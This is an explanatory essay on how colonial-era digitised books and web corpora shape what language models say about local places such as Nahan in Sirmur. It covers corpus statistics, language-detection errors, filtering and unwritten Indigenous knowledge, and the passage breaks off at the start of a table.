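# Digitised Books in AI Training Data: Colonial Perspective and What Language Models Know About Local Places

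## How text becomes what a model says about a place

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text. Developers take most of this text from the web, and many add scanned books, which came mostly from presses and libraries in Europe and North America. Officials, soldiers and missionaries wrote many of the older books about places that European powers once ruled. This raises the worries that models lack the knowledge of the people who live in these places and that they describe the places as their former rulers did.

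The example of a small town makes each worry easier to understand. Nahan is a hill town in the north Indian state of Himachal Pradesh and the seat of Sirmaur district. It had 28,899 inhabitants at the 2011 census. Under British rule it was the capital of a princely state, a territory with its own raja under British supervision. The British usually spelled the state's name Sirmur. Someone who asks a chatbot about Nahan gets a fluent paragraph within seconds. That paragraph is the result of many steps carried out by people and machines, and information can be lost or changed at each one.

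### From the event to the page

In 1815 the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India for Britain, drove the Gurkhas of Nepal out of the hills around Nahan. In *The Rani of Sirmur*, Spivak (1985) uses the Company's letters to reconstruct what happened next. The Company deposed the raja, Karma Prakash, and made his wife, the rani, guardian of their young son. It placed her under the direction of a British captain, Geoffrey Birch.

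Some seventy years later, Hunter, the Indian government's director-general of statistics, covered the same events in a few lines of *The Imperial Gazetteer of India* (second edition, 1887). He writes that the British expelled the Gurkhas and that the raja "was reinstated in his ancient possessions", apart from certain tracts. His entry on Sirmur leaves out both the deposition and the rani. Even a model trained on a perfect scan of the whole volume would learn from it that the Company gave the raja his throne back.

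The volume's opening pages show that Morrison and Gibb printed it in Edinburgh, Trübner published it in London, a copy ended up in Princeton, New Jersey, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, digitised that copy in 2016. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into machine-readable text, produced the version that a developer would use. OCR makes mistakes, and here it once renders Hunter's name as "Hnnte:" and an alternative spelling of Sirmur, probably "Sarmor", as "Sannor". In the scanned text of a later edition, *The Imperial Gazetteer of India* (1908), the imprint reads "AT THK CLARENDON PRESS".

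A human reader corrects such misspellings without noticing, and a model trained on enough examples of the right spelling can probably do much the same. Errors in figures are harder to correct. Hunter gives 4,240 Muslims in a population of 112,371, which is 3.8 per cent. The scanned text has "37 percent", most likely because the software missed a decimal point.

### From the page to the answer

Scanned text must still be selected for a pretraining corpus, the text a language model first learns from. A corpus can contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which is too much for people to read, so software does most of the selecting.

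*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rules for selecting training text. For WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Other developers rate a text by how closely it resembles writing they already trust, such as Wikipedia. The developers of C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, removed every document containing a word from a list of "bad words". Later investigators found that the list was poor at removing harmful language and disproportionately removed text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in African American English.

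Hunter's entry would probably pass both the likeness test and the word list. Although he writes of the people's "superstitious adoration and dread" of local gods, his English is correct and formal and contains no obscenities. A memoir in a mixture of Hindi and Sirmauri, the local language, would be less likely to pass a filter that compares text with English Wikipedia.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of text, such as "the chief town of Sirmur is", and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. ("Nahan", as a rare name, may take up two tokens or more.) The training program looks up the token that really follows and computes a penalty from the probability *p* that the model gave it:

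penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is 4.6 at a probability of 1 per cent and 0.7 at 50 per cent. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty.

The penalty measures only how well the model fits the text, so a sentence from 1887 pulls the parameters towards its wording whether or not it is true or fair. Desai and colleagues note that most pretraining datasets carry little or no information about where their material came from, so the sentence usually has no label identifying its source. A model can sometimes infer the period from the style or from a title page included in the text, but the data usually doesn't mark one sentence about Sirmur as a colonial official's and the next as a modern historian's. A model is also more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in its corpus.

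A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which typically uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, and which changes what the model will say. A pretrained model continuing a page of gazetteer prose may well write about "the natives", but the assistant built from it will seldom use the word that way. Learning more polite phrasing does not supply missing facts, so a model whose only source on 1815 was Hunter's account would still have no information about the rani.

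Many assistants can also search the web while they answer. The model then uses the retrieved pages as well as its parameters. For Nahan, those pages may include some that people in the district wrote last month. Search avoids the corpus filters, but somebody still has to write the page and put it online.

### Two claims that often travel together

Public discussion tends to merge the two worries. *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, a June 2026 Axios news report, opens with the charge that most mainstream models learn from Western writers, particularly white men, and mimic their values and biases. Near the end, it makes the separate point that many Indigenous traditions are oral, so models have no text of them to learn from, and that communities deliberately keep some knowledge private.

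The opening charge concerns colonial perspective, which means describing a colonised place or people in terms of the colonising power's categories, judgements and interests. The point about oral tradition concerns a coverage gap, where a corpus has little or no text about a place or by its people.

Much was written about Sirmur under British rule. Hunter counts 2,068 villages, 26,872 houses and 37,817 members of the Kanet caste, and describes the slate roofs and enclosed balconies. In 1907 the Punjab government's press in Lahore published a 144-page gazetteer of the state, and a copy survives in New Delhi. A corpus that includes these texts covers Sirmur in detail, but nearly always from the standpoint of a government that wanted to know whom it ruled and what they produced. The place of printing is a poor guide to that standpoint, since the 1907 gazetteer was printed in Lahore rather than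 Britain.

A corpus might contain only what a travel website would offer on Nahan: its elevation of 932 metres, its 1,733 millimetres of rain a year, and the buses to Shimla and Delhi. Such a corpus would omit almost everything the townspeople could tell a visitor, even though it contained no colonial perspective and no judgement of anyone.

Local authors do not necessarily write from a local standpoint either. Spivak quotes Haraprasad Shastri, an Indian scholar of Sanskrit, who wrote in 1925 that the Brahmins had preserved Hindu society by putting everything into writing and making it more and more rigid. In her reading, his account attributes to the Brahmins the same intentions as the British officials who codified Hindu law.

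The two problems can have the same cause. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that colonial languages remained dominant in the schools, courts and legislatures of many countries, which pushed other languages out of formal writing and left them with less text online. The paper cites a figure of 93 per cent English for the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at a time when English was the first language of about 5 per cent of the world's people. That figure is now dated, but many languages still have no official writing system. The two problems may still need different remedies, because adding text narrows the gap but does not change the standpoint if the new text is another gazetteer.

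### The corpus as an archive

Scholars suspected that a collection of documents could itself serve colonial rule long before language models existed. Spivak reads the East India Company's papers on Sirmur as texts that officials wrote for a purpose, whereas nineteenth-century European historians treated the state archive as a store of facts. She finds the officials "constructing the object of representations that becomes the reality of India".

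Part of her evidence concerns who could count as a source. Robert Ross, a Company officer in his early twenties, compiled a memoir on the hill states from hearsay and conversations held through interpreters. The Company's directors accepted it as evidence. They mildly suggested that he name his sources, but nothing came of this. They refused the same standing to a map "of Native hands", which General David Ochterlony would not risk relying on.

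The rani appears in these papers when she costs the Company money or threatens its plans. The letters record two specific things she did as regent: she took her husband's other wives back into the household, and she restored a great-aunt's pension. In early 1816 Birch reported that she seemed resolved to commit sati, burning herself at her husband's death. The governor-general wanted her alive to run the state and told Birch to use every means of persuasion. The letters don't mention the matter again. Spivak searched several other series of records in London for the outcome and found nothing. The Company carefully kept its cadets' baptismal records, but its officers wrote the name of Sirmur's regent as Gulani in one place and Gulari in another.

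Desai and colleagues apply this thinking to training data, treating pretraining datasets as informal archives, collections of mixed cultural material whose makers decide, as archivists do, what to keep. Archivists call judging a document's worth appraisal. A quality filter or a word list automates appraisal, and it reflects somebody's values. These choices also carry over into uses the makers did not intend. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus, a set of books, to train a model that measured the similarity of sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and copies still circulate although the original researchers no longer distribute it.

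Desai and colleagues set out several limits to the comparison. Archivists record where material came from and write guides to it, while dataset makers mostly do neither and choose text to improve a model's performance on later tasks. An archivist may consult the people described in an offensive passage in colonial papers and add a note to it, but a corpus filter only keeps or deletes the document. A historian who opens the Company's files can see that Birch wrote the letter and ask what he wanted, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually cannot trace it to a letter. The comparison also leaves open whether models describe places as gazetteers do.

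### The critics are in the corpus too

The origin of the old books probably does not settle what a model says about a place, because a corpus that contains Hunter may well contain Spivak too. A copy of her essay on the Rani of Sirmur is on the open web. She later combined it in a book with her better-known "Can the Subaltern Speak?", which had more than 9,000 citations by July 2014. The critics may well have more influence than the Company on what a model says about who the Rani was.

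They also disagree with one another. Moran (2014), in *'The Rani of Sirmur' Revisited*, returns to the Company's records and adds folk traditions and local histories, including a 1912 history of the state. Moran portrays the rani as an astute ruler, much like others in the western Himalayan elite. Spivak had suspected, though she admitted she could not yet prove it, that the Company wanted a woman as regent because it planned to break up the state. Moran counters with a letter of December 1816 in which Ochterlony professed an intention to restore tracts to it. Moran also calls her the Guleri Rani, the queen from Guler, another hill kingdom. If that is right, the officers probably mistook "Gulari", a title of origin, for a name.

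The three authors describe a restored raja, a queen silenced in the record and a queen who knew what she was doing. If a model has trained on all three, the account it gives will depend on how often each recurs in the corpus, how the user words the question, what post-training has encouraged and what a search returns.

Sirmur, however, is fortunate to have been studied by scholars such as Spivak and Moran. Hunter gives Siralkoppa, a market town of 1,954 people in Mysore, a few lines on its sugar trade, distillery and municipal income, and few places of that size have had similar scholarly attention. For them, the old official description may make up a much larger share of the text a model learns from.

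Different kinds of evidence test different links in this chain. Counts of digitised collections measure what libraries held, what scanners copied and what developers kept, but not how this text affected the model. Field studies cover the first link by recording knowledge that nobody printed. Training experiments, in which researchers add or remove books from a corpus and compare the resulting models, come closest to establishing how the corpus affects the model. Correlations between how often a place appears in text and how well a model answers questions about it cover the same step for many more places, but they control less well for other explanations. Audits put many standard questions to a finished model and measure patterns in its answers, which reflect the whole chain but don't reveal which link is responsible. Colonial perspective is hard to count, and much of the evidence on it comes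 from historians and anthropologists who closely compare a model's answers with what they know of the place.

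## What counts of digitised book collections show

Counting what digitised collections contain is the most direct way to look for a coverage gap. Scanned books suit this better than web pages because librarians have usually recorded each book's title, author, date and language. Harvard's digitised collection is the best documented.

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006 for Google Books, its project to digitise the holdings of large libraries. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Harvard team retrieved the scans from Google and made them into a dataset for training language models. The team released the volumes that HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, lists as in the public domain, meaning that copyright does not protect them, at least in the United States. These 983,004 volumes contain 242 billion tokens. Most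 of the team's statistics describe the full catalogue of 1,075,899 volumes, about 71,000 of which have no scanned pages.

Microsoft and OpenAI gave money for the work. Harvard Library supplies the text on request for non-profit, educational and research use, and several developers have already trained models on it. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these models. One, TypewriterLM, was trained almost entirely on Harvard's books, and only on English text printed before 1913.

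### Dates and subjects

Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date for 729,604 volumes. Of these, 650,979 appeared between 1820 and 1919, which is 60.5 per cent of the catalogue and 89 per cent of the dated volumes. They report that 36.6 per cent of the catalogue dates from between 1880 and 1910, but their table by decade shows that this figure includes all of the 1910s.

In those decades the European empires were close to their greatest extent. Only 15,035 volumes, 2 per cent of the dated ones, come from 1950 or later, mainly because copyright still covers many books published from 1930 onwards. India became independent in 1947 and most African colonies around 1960, so the collection can contain very little about these countries as independent states.

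The team trained a small classifier to sort the volumes by subject into 20 classes of the Library of Congress scheme, using little more than title, author, year and language. Language and literature is the largest class, with 23.8 per cent of the catalogue. Law has 12.9 per cent, philosophy, psychology and religion 11.6, and science 11.2. The next largest are the social sciences (5.1), agriculture (3.7), archaeology, biography and similar aids to history (3.4), medicine (3.2), and political science and the history of the Americas (2.7 each). The remaining ten classes, which include education, fine arts, music and naval science, each have less than 2.5 per cent.

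Someone looking for descriptions of colonies would probably turn to geography and anthropology (2.4 per cent) or the history of the world outside the Americas (0.7 per cent), but those figures are unreliable. The classifier learnt "history of the Americas" from books librarians had filed under "Indians of South America" or "Indians of North America", and it learnt the other history class from the single heading "World history". A gazetteer of Sirmur could end up under geography, political science or the social sciences, a class that includes statistics. The classifier matched the librarians' headings for 97.8 per cent of 1,000 test volumes, but the test used the same headings as the training.

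Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about "racism, sexism, colonial attitudes, and other forms of discrimination" in the books. They add that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic, and that the library's own descriptions may use outdated or offensive terms. They base the warning on what librarians know about books of that age, which is a good reason to expect colonial perspective in the collection. However, they did not measure how many books the warning applies to.

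### Dutch and Javanese

English accounts for 43.83 per cent of the tokens whose language the team detected, German for 17.30 and French for 14.01. Together with Italian, Latin, Spanish and Dutch, they make up 85.85 per cent. All other languages make up the remaining 14 per cent, and Russian, Greek and Hebrew account for almost a third of that.

The island of Java, which the Netherlands ruled for most of the period these books come from, gives an idea of what this means for a colonised place. Harvard's catalogue has 12,928 volumes in Dutch. The published tables stop at the thirtieth language, so they contain no figure for Javanese or Malay, but they do set a ceiling. The thirtieth language is Serbian, with 848 volumes, and neither Javanese nor Malay can have more than that. Dutch has roughly 25 million native speakers and Javanese roughly 70 million, which gives:

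Dutch: 12,928 ÷ 25 = 517 volumes per million speakers

Javanese: at most 848 ÷ 70 = 12 volumes per million speakers

The collection has at least 40 times as many books per speaker in Dutch as in Javanese. This ratio measures representational skew, the difference between a group's share of a corpus and its share of some stated benchmark. The skew would be much smaller if the benchmark were the books printed in 1900, because printers issued far fewer in Javanese than in Dutch. The ratio also doesn't show whether printers, Harvard's buyers or Google's scanning teams contributed most to the skew. A book in Javanese doesn't necessarily have a Javanese author, since missionaries translated the Bible into many of the languages they encountered.

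### Languages that should not be there

The token table lists 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language with a largely Romance vocabulary that a group of linguists published in 1951. At the collection's average of about 231,000 tokens a volume, that would fill some 2,800 books. The collection has only 15,035 dated volumes from 1950 or later, so nearly one in five of them would have to be in Interlingua.

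The same table lists 539 million tokens of Nigerian Pidgin, enough for 2,300 books. Nigerian Pidgin is a mainly spoken language with an English-based vocabulary, and very little of it was in print before 1930. The table also lists 537 million tokens of Mozarabic, the Romance speech of medieval Muslim Spain, of which only fragments survive. Scots has a real literature, but the table lists more tokens for it (1.8 billion) than for Portuguese. In the catalogue, Portuguese is the ninth most common language and Scots is not in the top 30.

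The likely cause is the detection software. It cuts the text into pieces of up to 768 characters and compares the three-letter sequences in each piece with those typical of 414 languages. A damaged page of Italian or Latin can resemble Interlingua, and an English table full of abbreviations can resemble almost any language. Cargnelutti and colleagues call the token figures coarse and advise users to compare them with the catalogue.

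Lowry-Duda and colleagues show how much a passage's length affects language detection. For paragraphs that occur more than once in the collection, they checked whether the detected language matched the main language of the book. Only 44 per cent of the paragraphs detected as Danish were in Danish books, but the figure rose to 87 per cent when they counted only paragraphs of at least 200 characters. Lists of Roman numerals, table headings and citations had confused the software. The figure for Latin rose much less, from 53 to 61 per cent, probably because scholars writing in other languages really do quote Latin.

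Scots, Interlingua, Nigerian Pidgin and Mozarabic together make up only 1.5 per cent of the detected tokens. Errors of that size hardly affect the share of English, but they can exceed the actual amount of text the collection has in a small language. A reader who trusted the table would conclude that Harvard has more text in Nigerian Pidgin than in Armenian. Counts of whole books are more reliable. Lowry-Duda and colleagues compared each volume's main language with the results of a different detection program, and the two agreed for 98 per cent of volumes.

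Even a correct count depends on the unit:

| Unit | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes, by catalogue language | 47.1% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Tokens, by detected language | 43.8% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Paragraphs, by detected language | 52.5% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Characters, by main language of the volume | 50.2% | 17.9% | 14.1% |

English makes up a smaller share of the collection's tokens than of its characters, partly because the software used to split the text into tokens, which OpenAI made for GPT-4o, produces fewer tokens for an English word than for a German one. Depending on the measure, 44 per cent and half can therefore both be correct figures for the English share of the collection.

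### Where a book comes from

Language is often a stand-in for where a book comes from, which can mean where it was printed, the place it describes or where its author came from. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian politician and scholar, published *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* in London in 1901. A count by language, date or place of publication cannot distinguish his attack on British rule from an official's defence of it.

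Harvard's dataset has no field for the place of publication, though a researcher could use its library identifiers to look the place up in a catalogue. Titles often name the place a book describes, but the only clue to an author's origin is the author's name, if one is given.

The British Library has released a collection that does record the place and country of publication. It consists of about 25 million pages that the library digitised with Microsoft. Almost all the pages in its breakdown by decade come from the nineteenth century, and 40 per cent come from the 1880s and 1890s. Its language table covers 14 million pages, 72 per cent of them in English. Of the 30 languages listed, only Indonesian comes from outside Europe. The table counts 418 pages in Indonesian and 204,759 in Dutch.

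The colonialism section of the library's dataset description lists randomly chosen titles containing "India" or "Africa". They include a correspondence with the India Office on colonising the Andaman Islands, memoirs of sport and military life in western India, and several accounts by missionaries and explorers. A random sample of all titles also contains a report on "the Zulu Country" by the War Office's intelligence branch. These titles make it plausible that much of the collection describes colonies from an outsider's perspective, but ten titles per search are too few to estimate how much.

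The samples also show the limits of searching titles. A search for "India" returned *The West India Commonplace Book*, which is about Britain's sugar colonies in the Caribbean. It also returned speeches that John Sullivan and William Eastwick gave at the East India Company's headquarters in 1844, objecting to Britain's recent annexation of Sindh. Another title in the samples, a Greek translation of Henry Morton Stanley's *In Darkest Africa*, counts as Greek in a table of languages, though it is a Welsh-born explorer's account of central Africa.

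The British Library warns that the books are not a representative sample of its holdings or of what publishers issued at the time. Projects that have to scan many books quickly tend to leave out very large and very small volumes, and they select books by copyright status and condition. Atlases and pamphlets may therefore make up a smaller share of the dataset than of the library's holdings.

### A corpus with more newspapers than books

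Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled *Common Corpus*, a dataset of about two trillion tokens of text that is either free of copyright or under an open licence. The largest part, Open Culture, contains 886 billion tokens from digitised books and periodicals. The rest is government documents, computer code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and similar sources.

Most Open Culture subsets are labelled by type of material. Those labelled as newspapers total 370 billion tokens and those labelled as books 238 billion, while mixed subsets hold most of the rest. American newspapers alone supply 199 billion. Newspapers are useful for learning about small places because a local paper may report on a town every week, while a gazetteer has one entry every twenty years. Towns in the United States and Europe benefit most. Langlais and colleagues write that they collected heritage material only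 from institutions based in the US or the EU, but their table includes 12.6 billion tokens of New Zealand newspapers in English and Māori, with no breakdown by language.

English makes up 48 per cent of the tokens in all of Common Corpus, French 14 per cent and German 6 per cent. Dutch has 8.06 billion tokens and Indonesian 4.38 billion, a much narrower gap than in the British Library's books. None of the Open Culture subsets is in Indonesian, so little of the Indonesian text can come from old books, and most of it probably comes from recent scientific papers. A corpus can therefore be more balanced between Dutch and Indonesian and still contain almost nothing that Indonesians wrote during the colonial period.

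Some of the smaller figures may again mislead. The corpus has 1.42 billion tokens of Haitian Creole, more than of Turkish, although no listed source is devoted to the language. This is probably another detection error. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million documents. That is about the number of articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia, most of which a Swedish programmer's software generated from databases. This text really is in Cebuano, but hardly any Cebuano speakers helped write it.

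### Pirated and purchased books

Large developers have also used books that are still in copyright. Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 e-books from a pirate site. *Massively More Training Text*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta trained its first two Llama models on Books3 and that Harvard's collection has five times as many volumes. Langlais and colleagues report that the original dataset went offline after a copyright complaint.

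The best public evidence on a developer's purchases comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors brought against the maker of Claude. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic built its library. The company downloaded Books3, then at least five million copies of books from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from another pirate collection. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

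The books in these collections are generally newer than those in Harvard's. In *Revealed*, an article in *The Atlantic*, Reisner (2023) found that most of the Books3 titles he could identify were from the previous 20 years. Many books on the second-hand market are probably also recent, since nineteenth-century volumes are a small part of the trade. Modern histories of India or Java, including critical ones, are therefore much more likely to be in Books3 or LibGen than in a public-domain collection. A corpus limited to public-domain books avoids a legal problem but leaves out most of what scholars from formerly colonised countries have published since independence.

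Alsup's order gives numbers of copies but little information about languages or places. It also distinguishes the books in Anthropic's library from the subsets the company chose for training, so even a full list of the library would not show which books Claude learnt from.

### What cleaning removes

Developers clean and filter a collection before training, so earlier counts may no longer apply. Harvard's first release already treated languages unequally. The team removed stray page numbers, rejoined broken lines and repaired paragraphs only in books in the five most common languages (English, German, French, Italian and Spanish). It released the remaining 127,000 or so volumes as raw OCR output, which was in worse condition.

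Lowry-Duda and colleagues extended the cleaning to all 250 or so languages in August 2026. They criticise the standard software used to prepare training text because it was designed for web pages. A filter that keeps only English would discard half of Harvard's collection, and removing every repeated passage breaks long books into fragments. Such software also tends to remove footnotes, indexes, publishers' notices and title pages, though the title page is often the only part of a book that gives its author and date.

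Their alternative is to label these elements and let each developer decide what to keep. The program marks title pages and indexes, the language of each paragraph, and passages that occur elsewhere in the collection. It does delete some things, including repeated scans of the same page, running headers and page numbers.

The rule for removing page numbers could delete figures from gazetteers. The program deletes a line if it is among the top or bottom five on the page, has at most eight characters, and contains at least one digit and at most one non-digit. OCR software sometimes puts every cell of a table on its own line. In a census table split this way, the program would treat "4,240" and "112,371", Hunter's figures for the Muslim and total populations of Sirmur, as page numbers if they were near the top or bottom of the page. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found 13,000 books from which the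 program had removed at least three "page numbers" per page, the most extreme being a book of multiplication tables.

Repeated passages are another difficulty. In English, 8.1 per cent of paragraphs duplicate one elsewhere in the collection, compared with 0.6 per cent in Russian, probably because the collection has many more English books that could be reprints of one another. For each group of duplicates, the program marks the copy from the volume whose barcode comes first alphabetically as the representative. A developer who keeps only the representatives might retain an official's paragraph in the original report but remove it from a critic's book that quotes it to refute it, leaving the critic's reply without the passage it answers.

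### Filters that reward familiar writing

The program also scores every paragraph by how predictable it is. A small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba predicts each token, and the program adds up the same penalties, −ln *p*, that a model receives during training:

bits per byte = (sum of the penalties) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented Latin letter takes up one. A low score means the model predicted the text well. The lowest score in the collection is for part of a 1906 list of patents, where "General Electric Company" appears repeatedly. Most of the highest scores are for text that the OCR software garbled.

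Developers often use scores of this kind to discard poor text. This works well for damaged pages, but unfamiliar writing also scores high. The typical score falls from about 2.5 for seventeenth-century books to 1.0 for mid-twentieth-century ones, partly because the model handles modern English best and partly because older pages are harder to scan. Lowry-Duda and colleagues report a median of 1.51 for the languages that their standard sentence-splitting program can handle, and 2.08 for the others, which include Arabic, Chinese and Sanskrit. If a developer kept only paragraphs scoring below 2.03, three-quarters of the whole collection would pass, but more than half of the paragraphs in these other languages would fail. Some would fail because they were badly scanned, and others because their language was rare in the model's training data.

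Lowry-Duda and colleagues therefore stress that the score measures predictability, not value, and they recommend comparing paragraphs only with others from the same book. They also provide a version of the text that drops the highest- and lowest-scoring tenth of each volume. In an English travel book, a local song or a list of village names may well fall into the highest tenth and be dropped, while the traveller's own remarks would usually be kept.

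Filters that compare text with approved examples have a similar bias. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favoured web pages resembling books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. When they applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, it tended to give higher scores to those from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy. Books influence more of a corpus than their own share because developers have used them as a standard for choosing web pages.

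That experiment concerned American pupils and a filter from 2020. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on web pages where people describe themselves, which made it possible to compare authors from many countries. Some filters selected mainly by topic. Programs meant to keep English text also missed some of the English written in certain parts of the world. Filtering may therefore still exclude the work of an Indian or Nigerian author who writes in English to reach more readers.

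Langlais and colleagues filtered their old books differently, training a classifier to find toxic language because they expected a model trained on the unfiltered text to reproduce it. The classifier can catch slurs and open contempt. It would probably let through Hunter's sentence about the restored raja, which is polite but leaves out the rani. Removing offensive passages may also make it harder to recognise that a source is colonial.

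### How much of the training text is books

None of these counts shows how much books contribute to today's leading chatbots, because their developers do not publish the share of books in the training text, though some used to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that two book collections made up 16 per cent of GPT-3's training mix. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) put the share of books at 4.5 per cent for Meta's first Llama model. Lowry-Duda and colleagues, writing in August 2026, find that even companies that let anyone download their models, such as Meta, Mistral, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot, reveal little about their training data.

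According to Langlais and colleagues, recent models with published figures were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If one of them had included all 242 billion of Harvard's tokens once, they would have made up roughly 0.7 to 1.7 per cent of its training data. The share could be higher, because developers often repeat sources they consider good. Meta, for example, used the books in its first Llama's training data about twice. Old books making up 1 per cent of the data would have little effect on what a model learns about the French Revolution, which has many modern accounts, but they could have a large effect on what it learns about a town such as Siralkoppa.

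## Studies of knowledge that never reached print

Scanning every book would still miss knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay by Dennison, who studies AI at Cornell University, gives two examples from India. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives old building methods, hoped to learn how to make a type of limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew how died first. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of lakes for centuries, sharing out the water, clearing silt and telling farmers which crops the year's rain would support. People restoring the lakes still ask Neeruganti elders for advice because the elders' knowledge exists only in speech, in their own language.

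Such cases prove that unwritten knowledge exists, but they don't show how much of it there is. Dennison turns to a study of medicinal plants for a number.

### Medicinal plants in 236 languages

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They gathered records of 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, according to *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, a summary from their own university, the University of Zurich. According to Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries*, they sorted the remedies into 20 broad categories, such as digestive problems, infections and poisoning. A "use" was therefore a plant paired with a category, and it counted as unique if the records listed it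 for only one language.

They found 12,495 uses, more than 75 per cent of them unique, which is over 9,300 unique uses, or about 40 per language. A chart in Public Health Post's *When Language is Lost* shows that one use appears in 30 languages and almost all the others in fewer than five. Less than 5 per cent of the plant species are under threat, but threatened languages hold over 86 per cent of the unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31 per cent in New Guinea.

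If a corpus contains nothing about the remedies of one Amazonian people, text about their neighbours will not cover most of those remedies either.

The study is weaker evidence about language models than people often take it to be. All 12,495 uses come from written records, so it leaves out remedies that no researcher noted. Some uses may look unique only because a botanist asked about a plant in one village and nobody asked in the next. The broad categories have the opposite effect, since two peoples who use a plant for quite different stomach complaints count as sharing a use. Knowledge held by speakers of only one language may also be written down in another. Botanists often publish such findings in English or Spanish, and some of their papers are probably in training corpora already. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte examined no training data and tested no model, so their 75 per cent is not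 the share of plant knowledge that chatbots lack.

*The forest of knowledge under global change* (2026) draws on a larger Amazonian collection of 76,390 published reports of plant use, but more than a third of them don't specify which language the knowledge came from. The researchers estimated future losses by assuming that knowledge disappears along with its language, which they call a worst case.

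The link between speaking an Indigenous language and knowing local plants and animals is stronger in some places than in others. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that, in tests of students, skill in an Indigenous language closely predicted knowledge of birds and of plant uses. Most local names for plants and animals there have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language. But Carolyn O'Meara, a linguist in Mexico City, told Popular Science that children may learn a language even when their village has a clinic and so nobody uses the plants any more.

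*Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) found that people in southern Italian villages with an old minority dialect first stopped gathering plants, then forgot how to prepare them. The plants' names lasted longest, mostly among speakers over sixty. A dictionary of plant names could therefore make a corpus look rich in local plant knowledge after the practical knowledge had gone.

### Hindi and Tamil in Common Crawl

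Dennison also gives figures for Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose public archive holds more than 300 billion web pages collected over 18 years. Many pretraining corpora, including C4, come from this archive. English makes up 44 per cent of it, Hindi 0.2 per cent and Tamil 0.04 per cent, yet about 7.5 per cent of the world's people speak Hindi, and Tamil has more than 86 million speakers. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) similarly puts Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati together at about 0.5 per cent.

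These are shares of pages, not words. According to Common Crawl (2024), its detection software recognises 160 languages and can find up to three on a page, but the published table counts only the main one. The software checks only ordinary web pages (HTML), so the table leaves out a Tamil report that a ministry uploads as a PDF.

Dividing each language's share of the world's people by its share of pages gives the representational skew:

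Hindi: 7.5 ÷ 0.2 = about 38

Tamil: 1.05 ÷ 0.04 = about 26

Hindi has fewer pages per speaker than Tamil, although Dennison calls Tamil's situation more dire. English's share of pages is more than twice its share of speakers.

The result also depends on which estimate of Hindi's share of the web is used. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, updated in April 2026 by OBDILCI, a group that tracks languages online, estimates that Hindi accounts for 3.77 per cent of all web pages and English for only 20 per cent. On the million most visited sites, it puts Hindi at 0.75 per cent. Using the whole-web figure reduces Hindi's skew from 38 to 2. If that estimate is roughly right, Common Crawl misses a lot of Hindi that is already online. For language models the lower figure probably matters more, because developers train on Common Crawl's archive, not the whole web.

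Combining several datasets adds less new text than their total size suggests, because they overlap. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, compared the Tamil parts of the main web datasets and found that 58 per cent of the Tamil text in C4 had a near-duplicate in CulturaX, another large collection. In a sample of sentences from CC-100, an older dataset, 79 per cent of the text was already in the larger crawls.

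### Invisible languages and former colonies

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, extended the comparison to all 7,613 languages in Ethnologue, a standard catalogue. They scored each language's vitality from its number of native speakers and a rating of how securely parents pass it on to their children. A second score, which they call digitality, combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an index of language archives and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They put both scores on a common scale and subtracted:

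representation = digitality − vitality

A negative result means that a language is stronger in daily life than online. Javanese, with 69 million speakers, has very little digital content, while Icelandic has a great deal for its 320,000. Khanna and Li sorted the languages into four groups:

| | High digital presence | Low digital presence |
|---|---|---|
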